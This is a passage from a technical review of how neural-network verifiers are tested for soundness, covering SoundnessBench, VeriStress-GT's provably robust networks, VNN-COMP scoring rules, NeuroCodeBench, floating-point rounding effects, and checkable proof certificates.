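Other faults do depend on network size. A verifier that runs on a graphics card may have separate code for problems that don't fit into the card's memory, and testing on a small network never runs that code. Rounding errors can build up from layer to layer, but the convolutional and fully connected networks here have at most seven layers.

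The comparison with fuzzing also overstates the scale of SoundnessBench. Fuzzers are effective largely because they try enormous numbers of inputs, whereas SoundnessBench has 26 networks, each trained for 5,000 epochs against an attack. DeepGalaxy is closer to a fuzzer in scale, but it tests verifiers without known correct answers.

### How large a bug has to be

To test how sensitive the benchmark is, Zhou and colleagues deliberately put bugs into the versions of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT that split the input region. They used four ReLU networks, each with one convolutional layer.

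One bug makes the verifier check too small a region. It replaces the radius ε with (1 − α)ε and moves the bounds on every hidden layer by the same fraction α towards the values at the central point. The table shows how large α had to be before the verifier made its first false claim and before it falsely proved every instance.

| Inputs | ε | α,β-CROWN, first | α,β-CROWN, all | NeuralSAT, first | NeuralSAT, all |
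|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 75 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 75 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Zhou and colleagues take these results as evidence that the benchmark works, and it did expose both verifiers once the bug was large enough. But the thresholds are surprisingly high. Every coordinate of a planted point is at least 98% of the way to the edge, so an α slightly above 0.02 removes the point from the region that the verifier checks. With α = 0.25, the verifier still passes the test, even though it skips the planted counterexample and checks only 0.08% of the volume of a region with 25 inputs.

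The verifiers probably ran out of time. A faulty verifier can give a false proof only if it finishes checking the shrunken region, which is difficult on these networks. Without any inserted bug, the same two verifiers proved only 35% of the regular instances on this architecture. The steep patch around a planted point may make its neighbourhood even harder to verify.

The second inserted bug randomly discards a share β of the new parts each time the verifier splits a region. The first false proofs came when β was between 0.38 and 0.45, and by 0.46 every instance had produced one. If each split creates two parts, an average of 2(1 − β) survive. When β is above 0.5, that average is below one, so the search eventually ends even if the verifier never proves anything. At β = 0.4 the average is 1.2, and the search keeps growing unless the verifier proves about a sixth of the surviving parts. The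 benchmark therefore revealed this bug only when β was nearly large enough to end the search without any proofs.

A much smaller β would still make a verifier untrustworthy. If it takes 20 splits to isolate a counterexample, a program that loses 10% of the parts at each split keeps the part containing the counterexample with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. It would miss the counterexample about 88% of the time, but the test can't detect this if the search doesn't finish within 100 seconds.

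A longer time limit would probably lower both thresholds, though not to zero. If training met its target, the wrong label leads by about 0.01 at a planted point. To claim a proof, a verifier has to compute a positive lower bound on a margin that falls to −0.01 or below, so its bound must be wrong by at least that much. Rounding errors are usually much smaller, so these instances won't reveal them.

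### What a clean result leaves untested

Most of the zeros in the results come from verifiers that gave no answer. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved no instances, regular or planted, on the tanh networks and the vision transformers. PyRAT proved none on the networks with tanh or average pooling. These tools produced no false proofs there only because they produced no proofs, so their code for those layers could still contain serious errors.

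For example, auto_LiRPA had the same pooling bug on the third network in the table of false proofs as on the second, and only the number of colour channels differed, yet neither verifier made a false claim on the third. The paper's averages imply that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for seven of the ten instances when it split by activations, so it never needed a proof for those. When it split the input region, it gave no answer on any of the ten. α,β-CROWN would have passed the benchmark if this had been its only pooling network.

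The absence of false proofs is stronger evidence on the fully connected networks. There α,β-CROWN proved between 45% and 75% of the regular instances, depending on the network type and the mode, and NeuralSAT proved between 50% and 85%. Neither reported a proof for any of the 31 instances with a hidden counterexample. At those rates, a verifier whose proofs were unrelated to whether the property held would almost certainly have reported at least one false proof. This is good evidence that the two programs handle small, fully connected ReLU networks correctly, apart from faults too slight for the test to detect.

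SoundnessBench tests only soundness, so it doesn't measure tightness or speed. The regular instances can't be used to measure them either, because their correct answers are uncertain. The attacks found no counterexample in any of the 260 regular instances, but they also missed 206 planted counterexamples, so they could have missed others. When a verifier fails to prove a regular instance, the verifier may be too weak or the property may be false. Measuring that weakness requires networks that are robust by design.

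### SoundnessBench in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team, which includes some of SoundnessBench's designers, entered a version of the benchmark in VNN-COMP. This version had 50 instances on one ReLU network with convolutional and fully connected layers. The competition report lists the network as having 1.7 million parameters and about 12,000 inputs. Both figures match the upper limits listed for a traffic-sign benchmark in the same table, so they may be a copying error.

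According to the benchmark's description, all 50 instances have counterexamples. This makes errors easy to recognize, but without the regular instances, a developer who knows that every instance has a counterexample can avoid all errors by never reporting a proof. Only three of the seven tools appear in the results.

| Tool | Counterexamples | Claimed proofs | Score without tolerance | Score with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
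|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 84 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 36 | 0 |

Without the tolerance, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with a counterexample for every instance and the other two tools with 30 proofs, each of which contradicted a credited counterexample. Apparently the submitted counterexamples for these instances violated the property only within rounding error, so the stricter check didn't count them against the proofs. With the tolerance, all 30 proofs became errors, which accounts for the entire increase in those two tools' error totals.

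The target margin in the paper is 0.01, ten thousand times the tolerance. If the competition network has similar margins, running it at the planted points would refute all 30 proofs without relying on a tolerance. Kaulen and colleagues report no such check, and the scores depended on the counterexamples that participants submitted. If the planted failures on this network are as small as a rounding error, some of the proofs may be correct in exact arithmetic. A bug seems more likely, because the benchmark's designers say that any claimed proof probably indicates one.

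α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, whereas in the paper's experiments the 2024 version had found almost none on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. Once a verifier finds the counterexamples, the benchmark is no longer useful for testing it, because it can no longer reveal false proofs by that verifier. Zhou and colleagues expected this as attacks improve, and suggest retraining the networks with the new attack in place of PGD.

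The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, one of which has residual connections (some layers add their input to their output). In their report, Ladner and colleagues say only that some instances contain planted counterexamples, so participants can no longer assume that every proof is wrong. CORA entered this benchmark again. Based on the error counts for the whole regular track, CORA returned at most one incorrect result here, and NeuralSAT at most eight.

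These limits can't be compared directly with the 2025 errors, because in 2026 borderline counterexamples no longer counted against claimed proofs. Under that rule, NeuralSAT and CORA would have kept the points for all 30 of their contradicted proofs.

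## Networks proven robust by construction: VeriStress-GT

VeriStress-GT, the generator that Troxell and colleagues released in 2026, builds networks for which the property being verified is guaranteed to hold. SoundnessBench has no instances with this guarantee.

The correct answer on these networks is always "proven". A timeout or an "unknown" means the verifier was too weak for the instance, and a reported violation is an error. Planted counterexamples test for the opposite error, in which a verifier reports "proven" for a property that is false.

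### Four constructions and their proofs

The simplest construction makes the network constant on the whole input region. Take one input x whose allowed values all lie between α and β. The function

t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

then equals t, because both ReLUs receive numbers that are zero or negative. With α = 0.4, β = 0.6 and t = 3, it is 3 for every x from 0.4 to 0.6 and rises outside that interval. If the first layers do this to every coordinate of a box, the later layers receive the same numbers for every allowed input, so the output can't change. However deep the later layers are, running the network once at the centre settles the label.

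Depth doesn't make this instance hard, though. Interval arithmetic also shows that both ReLUs are off throughout the box, so the later layers receive intervals of width zero. Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers; four solved all of these instances in four to six seconds on average, and the fifth could not process the networks.

The second construction uses pairs of ReLUs that receive the same number s with different biases:

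ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c.

ReLU never decreases, so this difference is never negative. The network gives the correct class a score of Γ plus the average of many such differences, and gives every other class 0. The correct class's score is therefore at least Γ higher than any other class's score on every input.

A verifier that treats the two ReLUs separately can miss this. If s lies between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = −0.1, the true difference lies between 0 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic puts the first ReLU between 0 and 1.1 and the second between 0 and 0.9, so its lower bound on the difference is −0.9. The triangle relaxation uses the same s for both ReLUs, but raises this bound only to −0.405. With Γ = 0.1, neither bound proves the property.

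Splitting on the second ReLU settles one pair. If that ReLU is off, the difference is ReLU(s + b), which can't be negative. If it is on, both are on and the difference is b − c = 0.2. But these networks are convolutional and repeat each pair at every position of a grid, so eight pairs on a 4-by-4 grid make 128 differences. If each has a lower bound of −0.405, the verifier has to settle 97 of them before the average bound rises above −0.1. That could take up to 2^97 cases if no split helps with another pair.

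The third construction uses convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. Every point in a box is a weighted average of the corners, and a convex function's value there is at most the same weighted average of its corner values. Its maximum over the box is therefore at a corner. Sums of ReLUs with nonnegative weights are convex, so the designer can find such a sum's maximum by evaluating it at every corner. A wrong class's score is the sum minus this maximum, minus a small γ. The correct class scores 0, so it wins by at least γ.

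For example, let two inputs lie between −1 and 1 and take

h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The values of h at the four corners are 2, 2, 0 and 0. With γ = 0.1, the wrong class scores h − 2.1, which is at most −0.1. Interval arithmetic treats both ReLUs as able to reach 2 at once, so its upper bound on the score is 1.9. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.9. A box with d inputs has 2^d corners, so the designer can check them all only if the score depends on few inputs.

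The fourth construction uses a mixed-integer program to find an ordinary ReLU network's exact radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. Troxell and colleagues used networks with 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 units, and set the radius to be verified at 50% to at least 99.99% of the exact radius.

### How far the labels depend on solvers

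Anyone can check the first three proofs by hand, but the fourth label depends on a numerical solver. Those instances are set at 99.99% of the exact radius, so even small solver errors matter. Gurobi, for example, stops by default once its best solution is within 0.01% of its proven bound. If a designer takes that best solution as the exact radius, the true radius could be 0.01% smaller, which is the instance's entire safety margin. Using the proven lower bound instead would avoid this, apart from rounding errors inside the solver.

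A label computed with Gurobi would also not be fully independent of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, since both can call Gurobi. A valid counterexample from a verifier can still reveal that a label is wrong.

VeriStress-GT also includes polynomial networks, whose activation function raises its input to a power. For these, the designers pick a point on the decision boundary and place the box just beside it. To check that no other part of the boundary enters the box, they search for a zero margin from 50 random starts. This doesn't prove that none exists, because a search can miss one. In SoundnessBench, 1,000 random starts of a different attack failed to find the counterexamples. The paper describes all 225 labels in its experiments as analytically proven, but 53 of them (31 exact-radius and 22 polynomial) rely on numerical computation. α,β-CROWN proved 16 of the 22 polynomial instances, so only the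 search supports the other six.

The hand proofs hold for real numbers, but the verifiers read networks stored as 32-bit numbers. Some corner networks have slopes of around a million. At that size, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.06 apart, so rounding could wipe out a small γ.

### Results for five verifiers

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 instances from nine constructions, with a ten-minute limit for most of them. Besides the constructions above, they used "mutually exclusive activation patterns" (MEAP), pairs of ReLUs whose inputs always add up to the same positive number, so at least one of the two is on. In the contractive networks, every layer shrinks perturbations, and a Lipschitz bound proves the property. Two more constructions use attention layers, which are central to language models. The table gives the number of instances solved, and a dash means the tool could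 not process the networks.

| Construction | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Corner check | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Contractive layers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
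| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |

These rows add up to 105 for nnenum, while the paper's summary gives 102. The totals agree for the other four tools, at 193 for α,β-CROWN, 188 for NeuralSAT, 160 for PyRAT and 122 for Marabou.

The contractive networks don't distinguish between the tools, but other constructions do. PyRAT solved every MEAP instance in 21 seconds on average, while NeuralSAT solved six and averaged 510 seconds, including timeouts. On the exact-radius networks, NeuralSAT solved eight more instances than α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP. All tools ran on a server with 32 CPU cores. In the competition, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use graphics cards, so some of their timeouts may be due to the hardware.

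Troxell and colleagues repeated only a few runs with different random seeds because of the computation required. A difference as small as 36 against 34 on the paired-bias networks could be due to chance, but the difference of 14 against 2 on the MEAP networks is unlikely to be.

The verifiers also reported eight violations that don't exist if the labels are right: five by Marabou, two by NeuralSAT and one by nnenum. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of them to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers made this error when the radius was 99.9% of the exact value, where the closest wrong class almost ties with the correct one. Running the network on the reported input would usually catch such an error without a known label. The labels are more useful for interpreting timeouts. α,β-CROWN left 32 instances unsolved, and unless some labels are wrong, each was a true property that it failed to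 prove.

### A bug in the handling of "or"

Troxell and colleagues found the most serious fault by reversing the exact-radius construction. They set the radius slightly above the exact value, which guaranteed a counterexample, and one verifier still reported proofs of robustness.

To look for a counterexample, a verifier checks whether each incorrect class can match the correct one. A single match is enough to disprove the property. In this verifier, a mixed-integer check that runs before the main search apparently returned only the result for the last class it tried. If the second class could match the correct one but the last could not, the verifier reported that the property was proven.

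Instances just above the exact radius are good at revealing this bug, because usually only one rival class can win there. With five classes there are four rivals, and if each is equally likely to be the one that can win, it is a rival other than the last in three cases out of four. At a much larger radius, the last rival is often among several that can win, and the faulty code then gives the right answer. The networks in SoundnessBench could not have revealed the bug, because they have two classes and so only one rival. The known-robust instances could not have revealed it either, because a proof is the right answer for them.

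The developers have since corrected the code. The paper withholds the verifier's name because of anonymous peer review and says only that the tool is open-source. The mention of a mixed-integer solver doesn't identify the verifier either, since both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT can use one.

### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues compute five numbers for each instance, which they call its Difficulty Profile, to explain why some instances time out. A network with a single pair of ReLUs shows how the numbers work. The correct class scores 0.1 + ReLU(x + 0.1) − ReLU(x − 0.1), the other class scores 0, and x lies between −1 and 1.

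| Component | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | smallest margin at sampled points | 0.1 |
| Relative interval gap | how far the interval bound lies below that margin, divided by the margin | (0.1 + 0.8) / 0.1 = 9 |
| Unstable fraction | share of ReLUs that interval arithmetic can't fix as on or off | 100% |
| Local-region complexity | logarithm of the number of clearly different gradients at sampled points | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
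| Effective gradient dimension | how many inputs share the sensitivity, averaged over the samples | about 0.1 |

The last component divides the square of the gradient's ℓ1 norm by the square of its Euclidean norm. The result is 1 if the margin depends on one input coordinate and r if it depends equally on r coordinates. Where the gradient is zero, the formula gives 0. In the example, the gradient is zero at 90% of the input points, which brings the average down to 0.1.

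The first two components overlap, although each component is supposed to measure something different. If the constant in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the relative gap rises from 9 to 900, even though the relaxation is exactly as loose as before.

Troxell and colleagues tested how well each component separates the instances that timed out from those that were solved. They also found that components interact. For instance, the unstable fraction made little difference to the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small. They did not test a formula for predicting the running time of new instances, and they don't claim that the profile alone accounts for running time. They kept these five components after dropping 22 others, many of them for weak correlation with running time or timeouts. If they made that choice using the same instances, the five components' scores are probably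 too favourable.

Some of the paper's explanations for why instances are hard are less clear than they look. On the existing benchmark oval21, at most two verifiers solved each of seven instances with an effective dimension above 1,000. The paper notes that this is more than twice any value on the MNIST benchmark. But MNIST networks have 784 inputs, so their effective dimension can't reach 1,000 however hard the instances are.

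On the corner networks, the local-region complexity is 0 and the effective dimension is close to 0. The formulas imply that the gradient was practically zero at the sampled points. But a score that peaks at a corner must have a nonzero gradient somewhere, so the samples probably missed those regions, as CLEVER's samples also can.

The difference between odd and even powers on the polynomial networks is also unexplained. With the same distance to the boundary, α,β-CROWN solved all four instances of degree 18, 20 and 22, and none of the four of degree 17, 19 and 21. Odd powers may be harder to enclose between straight lines because, unlike even powers, they are not convex.

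### Logical formulas with known answers

In VNN-COMP's SAT ReLU benchmark, a counterexample exists exactly when the logical formula encoded in the network has a solution. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind whose labels are easy to confirm.

For a formula with a solution, they choose the solution first and then add random clauses that it satisfies. For a formula without one, they start from the contradiction "x and not x" and repeatedly replace a clause c with two clauses, "c or y" and "c or not y". Since y is either true or false, the two together still require c, so the formula stays contradictory.

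The network encodes the clauses much as in the NP-hardness proof, and its first output is 1 only if all the clauses hold. Its second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs. Each term is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the sum is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output 1 and the second 0.

These labels also survive small numerical errors. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed a counterexample's outputs to miss a constraint by up to 0.0001. If the second output is at most 0.0001, rounding all inputs to 0 or 1 moves them by at most 0.0001 in total. When the formula has no solution, the rounded inputs violate some clause, so the first output is at most 0.0001, far below 1.

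The recipe also limits how hard the true properties can be. Undoing the replacements one by one leads back to "x and not x", so a contradictory formula built this way with 100 clauses has a proof of fewer than 100 steps. Many other contradictory formulas have no known proof this short.

### NeuroCodeBench and software verifiers

The recipe is part of NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 short C programs for software verifiers. These tools analyse the code that runs, including its rounding, instead of an idealized network. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, released the first version, with 607 properties. The labels in version 2.0 have four sources:

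| Source of the label | Programs |
|---|---|
| Running the code on every possible 32-bit input | 211 |
| Construction, as for the logical formulas | 370 |
| A counterexample from VNN-COMP, confirmed on the C code | 206 |
| A proof claimed in VNN-COMP | 125 |

Exhaustive runs are feasible for functions of one number, and they catch effects that a proof about real numbers would miss. For example, the activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls slightly just above x = 15. The 125 labels that come from claimed proofs are the weakest because they depend on other verifiers and concern the idealized networks, not the C code, as Manino and colleagues acknowledge.

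Some labels set by construction also need checking. One group of 18 networks is designed to keep the Euclidean Lipschitz constant at or below 1. When each of k inputs moves by at most 0.1, the output therefore moves by at most 0.1√k, which gives the true properties. For the false ones, the designers ran ten million random inputs, recorded the highest output, and wrote properties claiming that the output never exceeds some threshold. The hardest false property for each network uses that highest output as the threshold. The sampled input reaches this threshold without exceeding it, so the sampling did not produce a counterexample for these 18 properties. Their labels are still almost certainly right, because a random sample rarely hits the exact maximum.

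Another group has 80 properties about networks that correct errors in a signal. The first version listed 47 of them as true and the second lists 46, so at least one label or property must have changed.

The eight software verifiers in the 2025 study gave correct answers for 11% of the programs on average and wrong ones for 3%. CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but also reported 121 violations that don't exist. PeSCo produced ten false proofs, all on logical formulas that have a solution. ESBMC solved 162 programs without errors, but it solved the logical formulas only when they had five or eight variables.

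The history of ESBMC is the best evidence that known answers help. Its 2023 version gave 295 wrong answers on the current benchmark, largely because of a faulty algorithm that nobody had noticed before the first NeuroCodeBench came out. Manino and colleagues develop ESBMC, so they were well placed to trace the fault. The 2024 version gave no wrong answers, but the 2025 version gave ten while solving 231 programs. The 2026 version again gave none, but it solved only 114.

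### Hand-built difficulty and trained networks

A tool's score on hand-built networks is a poor predictor of its score on trained ones. Troxell and colleagues also ran their five verifiers on 30 instances from oval21, which uses trained convolutional networks. Marabou solved 20 of these, more than any other tool, although it had solved only 2 of the 14 MEAP instances. PyRAT solved 8, after solving all 14 MEAP instances. Nothing about training makes exact pairs of ReLUs or scores that peak at a corner likely, so a verifier can fail on those and still do well in practice. The constructions are better suited to testing one technique at a time, for instance whether a new relaxation accounts for two ReLUs sharing an input.

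Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, starts from existing networks instead. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, it rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, by turning ReLUs that never switch into ReLUs that do. An identity shows how this is possible:

ReLU(t) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(t − 2) − ReLU(2 − t)), for every t.

If t lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU on the left is always on, while the two inner ReLUs on the right both switch at t = 2. In the 2025 competition, Li and Nguyen rewrote networks from four earlier benchmarks, including ACAS Xu and oval21, and allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions.

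Rewriting preserves the correct answer but doesn't determine what it is, so the new version's label is only as reliable as the original's. Troxell and colleagues add that the method varies only one source of difficulty. Rewriting can still expose errors when the answer is unknown. If a verifier proves the property for one version and reports a counterexample for the other, it has made an error, unless the violation is as small as a rounding error.

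## Rounding error and checkable proofs

Most verifiers, and the hand proofs behind VeriStress-GT's labels, treat a network as a function on real numbers. Computers run the network in floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds results that don't fit. A property can therefore hold for the mathematical function but fail for the program that computes it, so the correct answer to an instance depends on which one is being verified.

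### A sum that depends on its order

Suppose a network's output is the sum of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the property requires the output not to exceed 0.6. On paper the property holds, with nothing to spare. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, use these three numbers to show that floating-point results depend on the order of addition. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, the two orders fall on different sides of the threshold:

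| Calculation | Result | At most 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 | 0.6000000000000001 | no |
| 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) | 0.6 | yes |

None of these decimals has an exact binary form, so even exact arithmetic on the stored values can give a different result from the decimals as written. The exact sum of the three stored values is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ larger than the stored value of 0.6. The property therefore holds for the decimals as written but fails for the exact sum of the stored values. In the running program, whether it holds depends on the order of addition.

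The error can also be large, because it depends on the size of the numbers in the sum and not the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Double precision can't represent 2⁵³ + 1, so the first addition rounds down to 2⁵³ and the result is 0. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1. A classifier that compares this sum with 1/2 would give a different label for each order. The same thing happens in single precision (32-bit) at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

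A network file usually doesn't specify the order in which terms are added. Different chips and software libraries group the terms differently, and on parallel hardware the order can change between runs.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that exact arithmetic would give. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce.

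Verifiers that compute in floating point can be theoretically sound if they use directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This isn't enough for practical soundness, because the deployed program may add numbers in a different order. If a verifier evaluates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1, every step is exact and its bounds are [1, 1]. These are correct for the real sum, but a program that evaluates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ outputs 0. In the program's order, the verifier would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2, giving final bounds of [0, 2], which contain both results. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it follows the order of a program that always adds in the same way, but this guarantee doesn't hold if the order is unknown or varies. Exact arithmetic doesn't help either, since the bounds would still be for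 the real-number function. The paper also shows that verified claims can fail on deployed networks because of these differences between real and floating-point arithmetic, and that every verifier it tested was vulnerable.

A proof holds for the program if its margin is larger than the rounding error. A standard bound says that adding three numbers in double precision, in any order, gives an error of at most 2 · 2⁻⁵³ times the sum of their absolute values. For 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 this bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a threshold of 0.61 would be safe. For the sum with 2⁵³ the bound is about 4, which is more than the result. To apply this argument to a whole network, a verifier would have to carry such error bounds through every layer.

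The software verifiers that Manino and colleagues tested account for rounding, but their results apply only to the C program they analyse. *No Soundness in the Real World* suggests fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because designers can bound its rounding error in advance.

A verifier that is sound in theory can still report false proofs in practice. Tsao and Talbot built JET, a verifier that uses directed rounding on both ordinary processors and graphics cards. PyRAT has directed rounding only on ordinary processors, because its graphics-card version relies on PyTorch, which gives no control over the rounding direction. Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine SAT ReLU instances from the 2025 competition, with attacks switched off and a five-minute limit. On two small instances, JET, NeuralSAT and Marabou found counterexamples, but PyRAT's graphics-card version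 reported proofs. α,β-CROWN also reported proofs for both on an ordinary processor, and for one of them on a graphics card. In the competition, where its attacks were on, α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark.

Tsao and Talbot attribute these errors to rounding. That is plausible if the networks resemble those of Manino and colleagues, where a counterexample must produce outputs of exactly 1 and 0, so a tiny error in a bound can rule it out. But the experiment doesn't trace the errors to their source, and a mistake in the code for equality constraints would look the same. JET gave no wrong answers, but it solved only those two instances and timed out on the other seven. The version of PyRAT with directed rounding solved one.

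### The 2026 tolerance rule

Competition organisers have to decide what counts as a counterexample when rounding affects the result. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed a counterexample to violate the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both be correct. For example, suppose a network returns its input x, with x between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output stays below 1.0000005. This is true for every input in the region, so a tool can correctly prove it. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input 1.0000005 counts as a counterexample, so a tool that submits it is also correct under the relaxed constraints.

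In 2026 the organisers applied no tolerance to the input. They ignored any output values a tool submitted and recomputed them from the input with ONNX Runtime, which runs networks stored in the standard ONNX format. They fixed the version at 1.26.0 and ran it on the processor of the machine type the tool's developers had chosen.

| Submitted input | Recomputed output | Result for the tool | Effect on other tools' proofs |
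|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly within the region | Violates the property | Full points | They count as errors |
| Exactly within the region | Misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴ | Full points | None |
| Exactly within the region | Misses a violation by more than 10⁻⁴ | Penalty | None |
| Outside the region | Any | Penalty | None |

Under this rule, the input 1.0000005 in the example fails. But a tool could submit x = 1, whose output of 1 is only 5 × 10⁻⁷ below the threshold, and earn full points for claiming a violation that doesn't exist. The tool that proved the property would also keep its points, so contradictory answers can still both score. However, a borderline counterexample can no longer cause a correct proof to be scored as an error. The output tolerance is also a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ used in 2025, and would cover many of the borderline violations that Troxell and colleagues saw just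 below the exact radius.

The rule can also let a false proof keep its points. If a real violation is so small that rounding hides it in the reference run, the counterexample earns points, but the proof it contradicts does not lose any.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge its limits. The reference output is a floating-point result, so it can differ from the real-number output that many verifiers analyze. Fixing the software version makes the verdicts reproducible, but another implementation could still give a different verdict on a point very close to the threshold. This could happen even within the competition, because developers can choose between machine types with different processors. A verifier can also lose points for a correct proof about real numbers. In the earlier example, if the reference program added 0.1 and 0.2 first, it would report a violation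 of a property that holds in real arithmetic.

### A certificate for each proof

A user can check a counterexample, but a reported proof usually comes with nothing to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of Marabou that also writes a certificate, which a small separate program can check. If the check succeeds, the user doesn't have to trust Marabou's search code for that answer.

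The method relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. If a system has no solution, there are nonnegative multipliers that turn it into an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1 when we multiply each inequality by its number and add the results. The multipliers are a proof that the system has no solution. (Equations can have multipliers of either sign.)

For example, suppose a verifier has to prove that the output of the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) stays below 1.2 for x between −1 and 2. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 4/3, which is too loose, so the verifier splits on the second ReLU.

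If the second ReLU is off, x is at most 1 and the output is r = ReLU(x). For x between −1 and 1, the value of r lies on or below the line (x + 1)/2. A counterexample would have to satisfy all three of these inequalities:

| Inequality | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2r − x ≤ 1 | Line above the first ReLU | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | Second ReLU is off | 1 |
| −r ≤ −1.2 | Output is at least 1.2 | 2 |

After multiplication, the left sides add up to 2r − x + x − 2r = 0 and the right sides to 1 + 1 − 2.4 = −0.4. This gives 0 ≤ −0.4, which is false, so this case has no counterexample. If the second ReLU is on, so is the first, and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1, which is also below 1.2.

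The certificate is a tree with one split and two leaves. The checker confirms that the branches cover both states of the ReLU and that the multipliers at each leaf lead to a contradiction. It doesn't have to repeat the search for the split or the multipliers.

Marabou's certificates work on the same principle but use equations with bounds on each variable. They can also contain lemmas, such as "if x ≤ 1, then ReLU(x) ≤ 1", which the checker accepts only if they follow a rule on a fixed list. Because Marabou may tighten bounds thousands of times during a search, it keeps one set of multipliers for each variable's current upper bound and one for its lower bound, and updates them as the bounds change instead of storing a separate proof for each step.

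Checking a leaf is easy, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Isac and colleagues note that a method that always produced short certificates would resolve a major open problem in complexity theory.

### What certificates cost

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned proofs for 113 of the 180 instances. Producing certificates increased its running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the instance. The 5.7% may understate the full slowdown, because the team switched off the parts of Marabou's bound tightening that could not yet produce certificates.

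The certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check. The failures were in 16 instances, and the other 97 instances passed completely. The team gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed that none of them had a solution, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's answers were therefore right, but rounding had probably introduced errors into some of the multipliers. When a check fails, the proof needs to be re-examined, but the answer may still be right.

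These certificates don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the instance before the proof begins. If preprocessing changes the question by mistake, the certificate can be a valid proof of the wrong statement. An error in reading the network file can have the same effect if the checker uses the same parsing code.

### Checkers with exact arithmetic

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that computes in floating point, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. Rounding can't affect a contradiction as clear as 0 ≤ −0.4. But if the computed right-hand side is −10⁻¹⁷, the exact value might be zero or positive, in which case the checker would accept an invalid proof.

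Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the checker in Imandra, a programming language with exact arithmetic and a built-in theorem prover. With the prover, they showed that if the checker accepts the multipliers at a leaf, no solution exists there. They also proved that the two branches of a ReLU split cover all cases and that Marabou's eight rules for ReLU lemmas are valid. They have not yet combined these results into a proof that the whole checker is correct.

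The old and new checkers both accepted every proof on 90 instances from a robot navigation task, so the experiment gives no example of an invalid proof that floating-point checking let through. The old checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the new one about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from data structures that they chose because they make the checker easier to verify.

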